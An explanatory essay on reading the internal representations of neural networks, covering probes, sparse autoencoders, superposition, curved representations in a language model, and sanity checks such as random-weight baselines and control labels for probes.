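# Reading the layered representations of neural networks, and what missing structure says about generalisation

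## Layers, representations and generalisation

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. It takes a list of numbers, such as the brightness of every pixel in a photograph, and passes it through a series of layers, each of which computes a new list from the previous one. The last list is the output, such as a label for the photograph or a probability for every possible next word in a text. The lists in between are the network's internal representations. These are learned rather than written by hand. During training, a computer program changes the adjustable numbers until the network's outputs fit a collection of examples.

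Interpretability is the study of what goes on inside trained networks. Researchers often hope to find recognisable structure in the representations, such as a layer whose activity maps positions in an image or groups words by meaning. Sometimes they find none, which can suggest that the network has merely fitted its examples, perhaps by interpolating between them, and will do badly on anything new. Whether that inference is sound depends a good deal on what "structure" and "new" mean.

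### Units, weights and training

The smallest part of a network is the unit. A unit multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds the products and another number called the bias, and applies a fixed function to the total. The result is the unit's activation for that input. The usual function in modern networks is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which returns the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. Without a nonlinear function like this, extra layers would not let the network compute anything new, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum.

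Units side by side form a layer. In a feedforward network, the simplest arrangement, the activations of one layer are the inputs of the next, so a network with three layers computes f₃(f₂(f₁(x))) for an input x. The number of layers is the network's depth. *Deep Feedforward Networks*, a chapter of the textbook *Deep Learning* by Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville (2016), explains that the layers before the output layer are called hidden layers because the training examples give desired outputs only for the output layer.

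The training loss is a single number that measures how far a network's outputs on the training examples are from the right answers, often the average of the squared differences. Gradient descent lowers the loss by starting from small random weights and adjusting them repeatedly. At each step, the program calculates how steeply a slight increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss, then moves the weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. The basic procedure is guided only by the loss, which is the same for a legible hidden layer as for an illegible one if the network's outputs are the same. Runs that start from different random weights can also end with different weights.

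A layer's representation of an input is the list of its activations for that input, taken as carrying information about the input. A layer of 512 units yields 512 numbers, which can be treated as the coordinates of a point in 512-dimensional space. Bau (2024), in *Geometry of Distributed Representations*, gives a reason for looking at one whole layer at a time, which is that in a feedforward network a layer's activations fully determine everything that comes after. Later layers therefore cannot recover information that an earlier layer has dropped.

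### A network small enough to read

The standard small example is the function "exactly one input is on" for two inputs that are each 0 or 1. A single weighted sum cannot compute it, because switching x₂ on has to raise the output when x₁ is off and lower it when x₁ is on, but a weighted sum gives x₂ one fixed weight. Under squared error, the best such model outputs 0.5 for every input.

Two hidden units are enough:

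h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

output = h₁ − 2·h₂

| Input (x₁, x₂) | h₁ | h₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The input pairs (0, 1) and (1, 0) both map to h = (1, 0) in the hidden layer. The four input pairs therefore become three points, and a weighted sum gives the correct output for all three. As the table shows, the hidden layer records how many inputs are on, but not which ones. The formulas already explained the output completely, but describing the hidden layer as a count makes the explanation easier to grasp. This is close to how *What is Interpretability?* (Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher, 2020) defines interpretation.

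Real networks are less obliging. Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville set these weights by hand, and they warn that gradient descent would usually not arrive at such clean whole numbers. *Feedforward Neural Networks*, a section of Poole and Mackworth's textbook on artificial intelligence, shows the difference on a task of similar size, "if x then y else z", where all three inputs are 0 or 1. A person building the network would use one hidden unit that switches on when x and y are both on, and another that switches on when x is off and z is on. After 10,000 passes through the examples, one training run produced this instead:

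h₁ = max(0, 2.47x + 0.0000236y − 2.74z + 2.74)

h₂ = max(0, 3.62x + 4.01y + 0.228z − 3.84)

The outputs are right to within 1%, and with some patience the hidden units make sense too. The learned h₂ is large only when x and y are both on, as in the hand-built version. The learned h₁ is positive in every case except x off and z on, and a negative weight in the output layer turns its zero into a "yes". So the trained network distinguishes the same two cases as the hand-built one, but with h₁ inverted. People have since read parts of much larger networks, so Poole and Mackworth are too pessimistic when they take the example as a sign that realistic networks have too many parameters for anyone even to try this.

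### Kinds of structure

Spatial structure is an arrangement of activations that mirrors positions in an image or in the world. Convolutional networks, a common design for images, have this structure built in, because their units sit in a grid and each unit takes its input from a small patch of the layer below. If a cat moves from the left of a photograph to the right, the activations that respond to it move the same way across the grid. *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks* (Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber, 2020) describes several systems that use this structure and treat every grid position as a candidate object.

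Semantic structure reflects meanings, categories or grammatical relations. In Bau's example, subtracting the list of numbers for "man" from the list for "woman" gives a direction in the space. If adding the same difference to "king" leads to somewhere near "queen", the direction represents a change of gender across many words, even though no one designed it to.

Writers use "hierarchical" in two senses. In the first, every deep network is hierarchical, even one with random weights, because each layer transforms the output of the layer below. The second sense makes a more interesting claim, that later layers encode wholes by combining parts that earlier layers encode. Greff and his co-authors give the example of a house, made of a roof and walls, with windows in the walls, and they explicitly distinguish this part-whole hierarchy from the feature hierarchy usual in neural networks. *The Representational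 Status of Deep Learning Models* (2023) argues similarly, from philosophy, that layers are plainly mathematical transformations of earlier layers, but that it takes further argument to show that they build meaningful concepts out of meaningful parts.

There is evidence of part-whole structure in the weights of at least one image network. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a unit in InceptionV1, a convolutional image classifier, that detects cars by combining window features in the upper part of its field of view with wheel features in the lower part. In the next layer, the network spreads the car feature over several units that respond mainly to other things, especially dogs. Someone who looked only at that later layer could easily miss the part-whole structure.

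Most language models are transformers, in which each layer adds an update to a list of numbers for every token (a word or piece of a word). In *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026) treated these lists as vectors and measured how much each layer of a small model, Pythia-410m, changes their direction. For 99.6% of tokens, they found small, even updates throughout the middle layers, which fits a picture of many similar layers averaging out one another's errors. If the layers were instead building increasingly abstract features, the lists should stop changing early for simple inputs and late for hard ones. The first and last layers behaved differently and may well do something more compositional.

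Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, skipped single layers of Llama 3.1 70B and recorded what changed downstream. Layers in the second half of the network mattered for the token the model was about to produce, but skipping them had little effect on its computations for later tokens. The model also did not use more layers for questions with more reasoning steps. Many of these measurements rest on only ten grade-school maths problems, though *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) reached a similar conclusion across model sizes and training methods. By contrast, *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) found that, among GPT-2 and Pythia models further trained on a relational reasoning task, those least constrained during that training arrived at plausible answers in earlier layers when the problem was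 easier.

A stack of layers can represent a part-whole hierarchy but need not, so a claim that a particular network has one needs evidence from that network. A network can also work without one. Liu and colleagues describe working models in the averaging regime, which they call inefficient but robust.

### Generalisation, near and far

Generalisation is correct behaviour on inputs that were not in the training set. It is the goal of training, and the textbook chapter *Generalization in Deep Learning* describes lowering the training loss as a means to that end. The two-input network above has no unseen inputs to generalise to, because its four training examples cover every possible input.

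In a better example, Poole and Mackworth trained a network with one hidden layer of 512 units on 60,000 images of handwritten digits and tested it on 10,000 others from the same collection. It labelled 98.4% of the training images and 97.0% of the test images correctly. This is in-distribution generalisation, because the new inputs come from the same source as the old ones. Classical learning theory mostly concerns this case. In *From Approximation to Emergence*, Zhao (2026) summarises its question as how large a sample must be before fitting it gets close to the best possible predictor for the whole source. Even here, how well a network appears to generalise can depend on the measure used. After fifteen more passes through the training images, test accuracy rose to 97.7%, but the test loss, which penalises confident mistakes heavily, became much worse.

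Out-of-distribution generalisation is correct behaviour on inputs from a different source than the training data. The joint distribution of inputs and right answers has changed, so P_train(X, Y) ≠ P_deploy(X, Y). *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) gives everyday examples: people's taste in films changes with age, slang comes and goes, and interest in advertisements for winter boots follows the seasons. As *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, calling a test out-of-distribution does not by itself identify what changed.

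In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) show the gap between the two kinds of generalisation. They trained 270 small transformers to accept or reject strings of brackets. Every training string either had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets *and* nested them properly, or did neither, so a network could score perfectly by counting or by checking the nesting. All 270 reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings of the same kind. The researchers then tested them on strings like "())(", where the count is right but the nesting is wrong. Some networks accepted these strings, others rejected them, and a small group judged by the first bracket alone. The networks' in-distribution scores had not distinguished these groups.

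### Finding structure, using it, predicting with it

We can ask whether a network's representations contain detectable structure, whether the network uses that structure to produce its output, and whether the structure predicts the network's behaviour on new data. The two-input network shows why a yes to one question does not imply a yes to the next.

We can add a third hidden unit, h₃ = max(0, x₁), with an output weight of zero, so that it has no effect on the output. The hidden layer now records which input was on, since x₁ can be read directly from h₃. Unused units are rarely this obvious in a large network, so researchers test for use by ablation, which means removing or flattening part of the activity and seeing what changes. Ablating h₃ doesn't change the output, but ablating h₂ makes the network output 2 for the input (1, 1).

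Now compare the original network with another that also gets all four inputs right:

output = max(0, x₁ − x₂) + max(0, x₂ − x₁)

The other network's hidden layer keeps (0, 1) and (1, 0) apart and merges (0, 0) with (1, 1) instead. Both networks have and use structure that can be found, but on the input (½, ½) the original outputs 1 and the other outputs 0. Anyone can work out this disagreement in advance because the formulas are so short. A reading of a large network is usually based on a sample of inputs, which may not show what the structure does on other inputs.

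Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) give a hypothetical example of this in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*. A network translates English into Spanish, and in its training data every doctor is male and every male is a doctor. A unit in the network causes it to choose the masculine article "el". The unit might stand for "doctor" or for "male", and both readings fit every training sentence. Ablating the unit on those sentences would confirm that it matters, but not which reading is right. The two readings would predict different behaviour on a sentence about a woman doctor.

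An attention pattern can predict how a network generalises even when it fails the test for use. In the bracket experiment, Li and colleagues looked at attention patterns, which show which brackets a network draws on when it classifies a string. Networks whose patterns tracked nesting on familiar strings usually rejected the badly nested new ones. But when the researchers ablated the parts of the network that produced these patterns, they found that some of those parts had been working against the nesting rule.

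It is just as hard to draw conclusions from failing to find a structure. The trained "if x then y else z" network has no unit that switches on when x is off and z is on, yet it gets all eight possible inputs right.

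## What it means to read a representation

The trained "if x then y else z" network does mark the condition that seemed to be missing, "x off and z on", with a zero in its first hidden unit. Someone looking only for a unit that switches on for this condition would miss it. Whether the layer "represents" the condition depends on what that word means, and researchers use it to make at least four different claims.

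### Four claims about a layer

The weakest claim about what a layer represents is that we can decode a property from it, meaning that some calculation on the activations recovers the property. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) compares how philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists talk about representation, and shows that this standard is easy to meet. For example, a person's heart rate would count as representing their level of excitement.

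A stronger claim is that the layer represents the property in a simple form, usually one that can be read with a weighted sum of the activations. In the two-input network, no weighted sum of x₁ and x₂ gives the answer, but h₁ − 2·h₂ does, even though the hidden layer contains less information than the inputs. Vision is a larger-scale example. As Baker and colleagues explain, the signals leaving the retina already contain the information needed to identify the object in view, but the brain has to process them much further before a weighted sum could identify it.

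The third claim is that the network uses the property. We can check this for the count of inputs by overwriting the hidden layer. The input (0, 1) gives h = (1, 0) and an output of 1. If we replace h with (2, 1), the values for a count of two, the output falls to 0 although the inputs have not changed. Overwriting the spare unit h₃ from the previous section does not change the output, so the network does not use h₃, even though x₁ is trivial to decode from it.

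The fourth claim is that the activation stands for the property, which means it can be wrong. Suppose x₁ and x₂ indicate the positions of two switches, and the wire from the second switch breaks. With both switches on, the network receives (1, 0), h₁ is 1, and the output is 1 when it should be 0. If h₁ stands for the number of switches that are on, then h₁ is wrong, and this error explains the wrong output. If h₁ stands only for the sum of the numbers that reached the network, it is always correct. The formulas are the same on both readings, so we have to consider what the network is for to choose between them.

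Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, combines three of these claims into a test: the activations must carry information about the property, the system must use that information for its task, and misrepresentation must be possible. In a hypothetical example from the paper, BERT, an early transformer language model, judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, and a researcher suggests that it mistook "waltzes" for a verb. This explanation is right only if something inside BERT marks words as nouns or verbs, the mark affects the judgement, and the mark can be wrong. The explanation would be well supported if editing the activations to mark "waltzes" as a noun also corrected the judgement.

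Harding proposes testing whether a system uses information about a property by editing its activations to make the property harder to read while leaving everything else alone. An edit *a* to the activations h has to satisfy H(g(a(h))) > H(g(h)) for every plausible decoder g, where H measures how uncertain the decoder's prediction is. If the system then does worse at its task, it was using the information. Such an edit is difficult to make in practice because nobody knows exactly how the later layers decode the property, which is why the condition covers every plausible decoder. The same activations also carry many properties, so an edit aimed at one can easily disturb another.

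Not everyone accepts that a representation must be able to be wrong. *Representation in large language models* (2025) omits this requirement because neither representation nor misrepresentation explains a system's behaviour on its own. *Readout Representation* (2025) defines a representation by what we can recover from the activations, whatever caused them, so that the definition also covers illusions and mental imagery. Harding's version is more useful for finding where a network will fail, because it requires that internal errors be possible, and such an error could explain a failure.

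A similar distinction applies to explanations of whole networks. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps also match the model's activations. The previous section described two networks that detect when exactly one input is on. The explanation "it counts the inputs" gives the right outputs for both, but only the first network has a hidden layer that counts.

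### Reading single units

The most direct way to read a unit is to find the images that activate it most strongly, either by generating them from scratch or by sorting a large collection by the unit's activation. A person then decides what those images have in common.

Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, describe a way of scoring this. Participants see nine images that excite a unit strongly and nine that excite it weakly, and choose which of two new images also excites it strongly. If most choose correctly, they have learned something about the unit from the first images that carries over to new ones. Photographs from a collection have consistently helped participants more than generated images.

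An activation map shows which parts of a particular input a layer is sensitive to. It is the gradient of the layer's activations with respect to the input, ∂f/∂x, and is largest where a small change to the input would change the activations most. Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, computed one for a transformer that classifies sounds from spectrograms. At the sixth layer, the map highlighted particular moments in the middle and high frequencies. The map shows where the layer is sensitive, but the reader still has to work out what the layer does with the sound there.

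Network Dissection replaces the person naming pictures with labelled data. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, assembled images in which annotators had outlined objects, parts and materials, and added labels for textures, scenes and colours. For each unit, they chose a threshold that its activation exceeded at only 0.5% of positions across the collection. They then compared the regions above the threshold with the labelled regions for each concept:

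IoU = pixels in both regions ÷ pixels in either region

This is the intersection over union. If a unit's active regions cover 100 pixels, the lamps in the images cover 150, and 50 pixels are in both, the score is 50 ÷ 200 = 0.25. Bau and his co-authors counted a unit as a detector for its best-matching concept if the score was above 0.04. The method can only find concepts that someone has labelled, so a unit that responds perfectly to an unlabelled concept will look uninterpretable.

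A unit can be informative without matching an outline well, so a threshold of 0.04 is more reasonable than it sounds. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) studied VGG-16, a convolutional network trained to recognise scenes such as runways and hangars. One unit responded to airplanes, although "airplane" was never a training label. Its score was only 0.09, but checking whether its activation passed a threshold distinguished airplanes from other objects in a separate image collection with 85.6% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%.

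The researchers also tested whether the network relied on individual units to classify scenes. The four units that mattered most for recognising ski resorts responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees. Setting these four to zero lowered the network's accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes from 81.4% to 64.0%. Removing the 20 most important units lowered it to 53.5%, close to chance, while accuracy over all 365 kinds of scene fell by less than one percentage point. When the researchers instead removed the other 492 units in the layer, accuracy on ski resorts fell only to 77.7%.

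In a further experiment in the 2017 study, Bau and colleagues randomly rotated the activations of the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, another image network, so that each new unit was a mixture of all the old ones. The number of distinct concepts with a matching unit fell by 80%. If the next layer first undoes the rotation, the network's output is identical to the original's on every input, so it generalises equally well despite losing most of its readable units.

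### Reading a whole layer with probes

A probe is a small model that researchers train to predict a property from a layer's activations, without changing the network itself. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, attached one to many layers of several image classifiers. At layer k, the probe calculates

prediction = softmax(W·h_k + b)

where h_k is the list of activations, W and b are the probe's own weights and biases, and softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities. The outcome is an error rate on images that the probe was not trained on. A low error means that weighted sums of the activations are enough to pick out the right answer, so a successful linear probe supports the first two claims at once. It does not address the other two.

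In ResNet-50, an image classifier, probes for the 1,000 possible labels had an error of 99% at the input, 94% after the first block of layers and 31% after the last. Later layers cannot add information about the right label, so the error falls because they put the existing information into a format that the probes can use more easily. Alain and Bengio illustrate the difference with a photograph of a lion next to the same kind of data printed as hexadecimal code. A person would probably recognise the danger much more slowly from the code than from the photograph.

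Researchers can use the same method for any property that they can label, such as whether a word is a noun. *Probing Classifiers* (2021) describes training the probe as a way of estimating the mutual information between the activations and the property, which is the amount that knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. Harding writes it as

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

where H(Z) is the uncertainty about the property Z, and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains once the activations are known. The probe's average loss can never be lower than H(Z | h). A low loss therefore guarantees that the information is there, but a high loss leaves the question open, because a different probe might have done better. This makes a failed probe much weaker evidence than a successful one, even before considering whether the network uses the property.

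### Grammar as distance

Some properties have more structure than a label. The sentence "The chef who ran to the store was out of food" contains the words "the store was out of food", but the chef was out of food, not the store. Linguists show this with a parse tree, which links each word to the word it depends on. *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, which explains a method by Hewitt and Manning, counts the links between words in this tree. "Chef" is one link from "was", and "store" is four links away.

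The structural probe looks for a way of viewing the word representations in which distances match these counts. It learns a single table of numbers B, the same for every sentence, and measures the distance between words i and j as

d(i, j) = ‖B(h_i − h_j)‖²

that is, it subtracts one word's activations from the other's, transforms the difference with B, and adds up the squares of the results. Training adjusts B to make these distances as close as possible to the numbers of links in trees drawn by people. Squaring has a geometric justification. If every link were a step of length one in its own perpendicular direction, two words k links apart would be √k apart by Pythagoras' theorem, and the squared distance would be exactly k.

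For a new sentence, connecting all the words with the shortest possible total distance gives a predicted tree, and the probe succeeds if this tree resembles the one a linguist would draw. Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, found suitable transformations for BERT and for an older language model called ELMo, but not for simpler baselines. The baselines' failure makes it less likely that the probe itself had learned grammar from the labelled trees. The result still supports only the first two claims, because a layer can contain a tree that later layers don't use.

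Distances also show only that two words are linked, not which depends on the other or whether the link joins a verb to its subject or its object. Hewitt and Manning recovered the direction of each link with a second probe for depth in the tree. *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* (2024) introduces the polar probe, an extension that also recovers the type of link. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025) applies both methods to newer language models, and *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026) uses the structural probe at every layer to look for finer distinctions between kinds of clause.

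### What changes from layer to layer

The first well-known example of a progression through the layers came from image networks. Early units respond to edges at particular angles, slightly later units combine edges into curves, and later units still respond to textures, parts and objects. In AlexNet, Bau and colleagues found that colours and textures dominated the first two convolutional layers, while the fifth had far more units that matched parts and objects. The change can be gradual. In VGG-16, they matched units to 28 kinds of object and 25 kinds of part two layers before the last convolutional layer, and to 51 kinds of object and 22 kinds of part in the last.

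Part of this pattern may come from the labels. When people judged individual units in AlexNet, they accepted the automatic description for 71% of the interpretable units in the fifth layer but only 37% in the first, where the available colour and texture labels often did not fit. The pattern also does not hold for all image networks. A generator does the reverse of a classifier, turning a list of random numbers into a picture. In a generator of kitchen scenes, units that matched objects and parts were most common in the middle layers.

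In the classic result for language, Tenney, Das and Pavlick reported in 2019 that probes could identify parts of speech from BERT's earlier layers, then grammatical relations, the roles of "who did what to whom" and finally references between phrases from later ones. Older language software carried out these tasks in roughly the same order. Each kind of information was spread over a range of layers, and the ranges overlapped. *Derivational Probing* (2025) combines this approach with the structural probe to follow how a single parse tree forms from layer to layer.

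None of these progressions is a part-whole hierarchy as the previous section defined it. Nouns can become easy to read before subjects do even if the network doesn't build subjects from nouns. To show that it does, we would have to trace the connections between layers, as Olah's team did for the car, its windows and its wheels.

### More features than units

One layer later, the car feature was mixed with features for dogs. A common explanation for such mixing is superposition, in which a layer encodes more features than it has units by overlapping them.

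A layer of two units can hold three features if it gives each one a direction, at 120° to the other two:

a = (1, 0)

b = (−0.5, 0.87)

c = (−0.5, −0.87)

Activations may be negative here, as they can be in the lists that transformer layers update. A ReLU unit in the next layer reads a feature by using the numbers for that feature's direction as its weights, with a bias of zero. If only feature a is present, the readings for a, b and c are 1, 0 and 0, which is correct. If a and b are present together, the readings are about 0.5, 0.5 and 0, weaker but still usable. If all three are present, they cancel out and both activations are zero. The arrangement therefore suits features that rarely occur together, and most things are absent from most photographs and sentences.

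This layer is hard to interpret one unit at a time because the first unit gives the same reading for b as for c. In a real layer with hundreds of overlapping features, several unrelated features will activate any given unit. The three directions each have one clear meaning. Klindt and colleagues found evidence for this in an early 256-unit layer of an image classifier. They grouped similar patterns of activation and took the centre of each group as a direction. The images that most strongly activated these directions resembled one another more than the images that most strongly activated single units.

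This is compatible with the rotation experiment, in which changing the directions destroyed most of the detectors, because that experiment chose its directions at random. The two results suggest that a single unit is easier to read than an arbitrary mixture of units, but harder to read than a well-chosen one. Klindt and his co-authors suggest that single units make any sense at all because functions such as ReLU act on each unit separately, which favours lining some features up with single units.

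Sparse autoencoders are the main tool for finding good directions automatically. An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its own input, which in this case is a list of activations h from the network under study. Cirillo and colleagues give the standard form, written here with z for the features:

z = ReLU(W_enc·h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec·z + b_dec

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ·‖z‖₁

The first line turns the activations into a longer list of feature strengths, often many times longer. The second rebuilds the activations by multiplying each feature's direction by its strength and adding the results. The loss combines the reconstruction error with a penalty on the total strength of the features, and λ sets the balance between them. The penalty pushes most feature strengths to zero for any given input. A good result reconstructs the activations accurately from a few features at a time. Researchers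 also want each feature to make sense, which they usually check by looking at the inputs on which it is strongest.

The loss has no term for meaning, so the last check can fail even when the other two succeed. Cirillo and his co-authors also warn that the list of features may not contain the concept someone is looking for. If a sparse autoencoder has no feature for a concept, the network may still represent it.

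### Directions and curves

Linear probes and sparse autoencoders both rely on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a network encodes a concept as a direction, with the distance along it showing how strongly the concept is present. There is good reason to expect this, since each unit in the next layer starts by taking a weighted sum, which measures position along a direction. The success of probes on grammar, object classes and much else supports the modest form of the hypothesis, that networks encode many concepts this way. The stronger form, that directions are the basic elements of everything a network represents, is much harder to defend.

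*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) provides a detailed counterexample. It examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, predicts line breaks in text with a fixed line width. The model receives only a sequence of tokens, so it has to track the number of characters in the current line, infer the line width from earlier lines, and determine whether the next word will fit.

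A linear probe predicts the character count from the activations after layer 1 almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.985 out of a possible 1, but this doesn't show that the model stores the count along a straight line. When Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a twisting curve, and it took six dimensions to capture 95% of their variation. The probe had found one direction along which the count rises steadily, but not the rest of the curve's shape.

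The model uses the curve. When the researchers removed those six dimensions, its predictions became much worse where the next token was a line break and hardly changed elsewhere. Replacing the average activations for one count with those for another also changed whether the model broke the line, even though the text was the same.

The bends keep the 150 counts distinct at similar magnitudes. Along a straight line, either neighbouring counts would be too close to tell apart or the largest would need enormous activations. The bends also let the model compare the count with the line width. Attention heads, the parts of a transformer that compare positions in a text, work by multiplying lists of numbers. If the count and the line width were single numbers, their product would grow with both, with no peak where they match. With curves, an attention head can rotate one to line up with the other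 at a slight offset, so it responds most strongly when the line is nearly full. One head of this kind gives similar results for 5 and 17 characters remaining, and the model tells them apart by combining several heads with different offsets.

Five attention heads in the first layer give a good estimate of the character count, and heads in the second layer refine it. Near the end of the model, the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word are represented in almost perpendicular directions, which makes it simple to choose between a word and a line break. Gurnee and colleagues also found "visual illusions", sequences of characters that disrupt the count and, as with the broken wire, the behaviour that depends on it, in this case the line break. The character count is therefore one of the few cases with evidence for all four claims.

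Sparse features can describe a curve, but only in pieces. In the counting study, ten features from a close relative of a sparse autoencoder each covered a range of character counts, and together they reproduced the curve well. *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, examines the problem more generally. A sparse autoencoder may give each point on a curve its own feature, or cover the whole curve with a few shared features that act as coordinates. On real networks, Goodfire found something in between, with overlapping features that each covered a region. In one example, a curved representation of temperature was split into separate features for cold weather and extreme heat. Both labels were reasonable, but neither label showed that the features belonged to one scale. Goodfire recovered larger structures, including some in the language model Llama 3.1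 8B, by grouping features according to when they were active.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) argues that a representation is carried by whatever plays the right causal role in the computation, which is generally something more abstract than a single unit or a set of units. Some regularities in behaviour may have no representation of their own. A chess program that searches ahead can reliably bring its queen out early without encoding a preference for doing so, because the behaviour results from the search.

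Even the counting curve was easy to miss. Gurnee and colleagues first tried to find the mechanism with probes and by swapping activations, but made little progress, even though the model was breaking lines correctly. They later concluded that they had been probing for quantities that the model does not represent cleanly. They found the curve only after using a dictionary of features to get an idea of what to look for.

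## When a reading can be trusted

Gurnee and colleagues nearly missed a real structure. Interpretability methods can also find structure that the network never learned or does not use. Researchers have documented this problem for probes, sparse autoencoders and interventions, and have described checks that catch much of it.

### Structure in untrained networks

A simple check is to apply the same method to a network with random weights. Any structure that also appears in the random network is not evidence of learning.

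The check became well known through saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect an image classifier's output. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues replaced the weights of trained classifiers with random ones, one layer at a time, starting from the output, and recomputed the maps at each stage. Maps made from plain gradients changed, but those made with guided backpropagation kept outlining the object in the picture even when the network could no longer recognise it. These maps had looked convincing largely because they traced the picture's edges, which don't depend on the network.

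In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues ran the same kind of check on sparse autoencoders. They took Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights and made copies with the trained weights replaced by random numbers of a similar size. They then trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of the originals and the copies, and scored the features automatically. To score a feature, a language model reads passages that activate it and writes a short description of it. The model then uses that description to judge whether the words marked in new passages are the ones that activate the feature. The feature gets a high score if these judgements are accurate.

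In the larger models, features from the random networks scored about as well as features from the trained ones. The random networks predicted text very badly, so a network can have readable features even when it does its task badly.

The features probably come from the text. Suppose a layer's activations are h = D·z, where z is a long list of feature strengths, mostly zero, and the columns of D are the features' directions. A random table of weights W turns h into

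W·h = (W·D)·z

The directions have changed, but the same few features are present in each case, so a sparse autoencoder can still find them. ReLU units complicate this, but Heap and colleagues found in small simulations that random networks with ReLUs kept much of the sparse structure and may even have added some. They also fed the trained model a new list of random numbers each time a word appeared, so that no word had a stable identity, and scores fell almost to chance.

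The scores did separate trained from random networks in some earlier work on one-layer transformers, and Heap and colleagues saw a clearer gap in their own smallest models. Features in the trained networks also responded to a wider variety of words in later layers, as abstract features should, while those in the random networks mostly stayed tied to one word or a few. Heap and colleagues object to treating a high average score as proof that sparse autoencoders learn something from trained networks, but given these differences they do not conclude that the autoencoders learn nothing from them.

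Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the network trained and randomised part of the autoencoder instead. In one version, each feature's direction started out random and had to stay close to where it started. These features scored 0.88 for interpretability, against 0.90 for a normal autoencoder. The result is less damaging than it sounds, because "close" meant a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. Cosine similarity is 1 for two identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, so a feature could end up at

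0.8·r + 0.6·u

where r is its random starting direction and u is any perpendicular direction that training prefers. That leaves plenty of room to learn. When the researchers fixed the directions completely, the autoencoder explained 58% of the variation in the activations, compared with 79% for the looser version and 85% for a normal one. Training does improve the dictionary, then, but the interpretability score hardly registers the improvement.

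### Probes that can fit anything

On a wide layer, a linear probe can fit labels that have nothing to do with the input. Suppose a layer has 4,096 units and a researcher trains a probe on 4,000 examples, each labelled +1 or −1. To fit them perfectly, the probe needs weights w and a bias b such that

w·h_i + b = y_i

for every example i. That makes 4,000 equations with 4,097 unknowns, the 4,096 weights and the bias. They have a solution for any labels at all unless the activations happen to line up in a special way. The researcher could assign the labels by tossing a coin and still get a perfect fit.

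Thomas Cover worked out the general rule in 1965. Take N points in d dimensions, in general position, which for points in a plane means that no three are on one line. The number of ways to label them that a flat boundary can separate is

2 × [C(N−1, 0) + C(N−1, 1) + … + C(N−1, d)]

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. For up to d + 1 points, this equals 2^N, which is every possible labelling. Four points in a plane have 16 labellings, and the formula gives 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14. For the four inputs of the small network at the start, the two missing labellings are "exactly one input is on" and its opposite, which is why that network needed a hidden layer.

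A flat boundary can separate exactly half of the possible labellings of N examples in d dimensions when N = 2(d + 1). If d is large, this fraction falls abruptly from nearly one to nearly zero as N passes that threshold. In a layer of 4,096 units, for example, a linear probe can fit almost any labelling of 7,500 examples but almost no labelling of 9,000. A perfect fit to the training examples is therefore no evidence that the reading can be trusted when N is below the threshold.

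The usual remedy is to test the probe on examples it was not trained on, where a probe that has fitted labels set by coin tosses will be right half the time. Alain and Bengio did this, and so do most later studies. But the test can fail for language, because the same words appear in both the training and test sentences. A probe for nouns might memorise that "chef" is a noun and then label it correctly in every new sentence.

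Hewitt and Liang proposed control labels in 2019 to detect this. The researcher gives every word in the vocabulary an arbitrary label, so that "chef" is always a 1 and "store" always a 0, and trains the same kind of probe on these labels. The probe can only do well by memorising words. Subtracting its accuracy from the accuracy on the real labels gives the probe's selectivity. If a probe gets 95% on nouns and 93% on arbitrary labels, we learn very little about grammar from its accuracy. The layer may still encode grammar, since a probe that can memorise doesn't necessarily do so. A less flexible probe could show whether it does.

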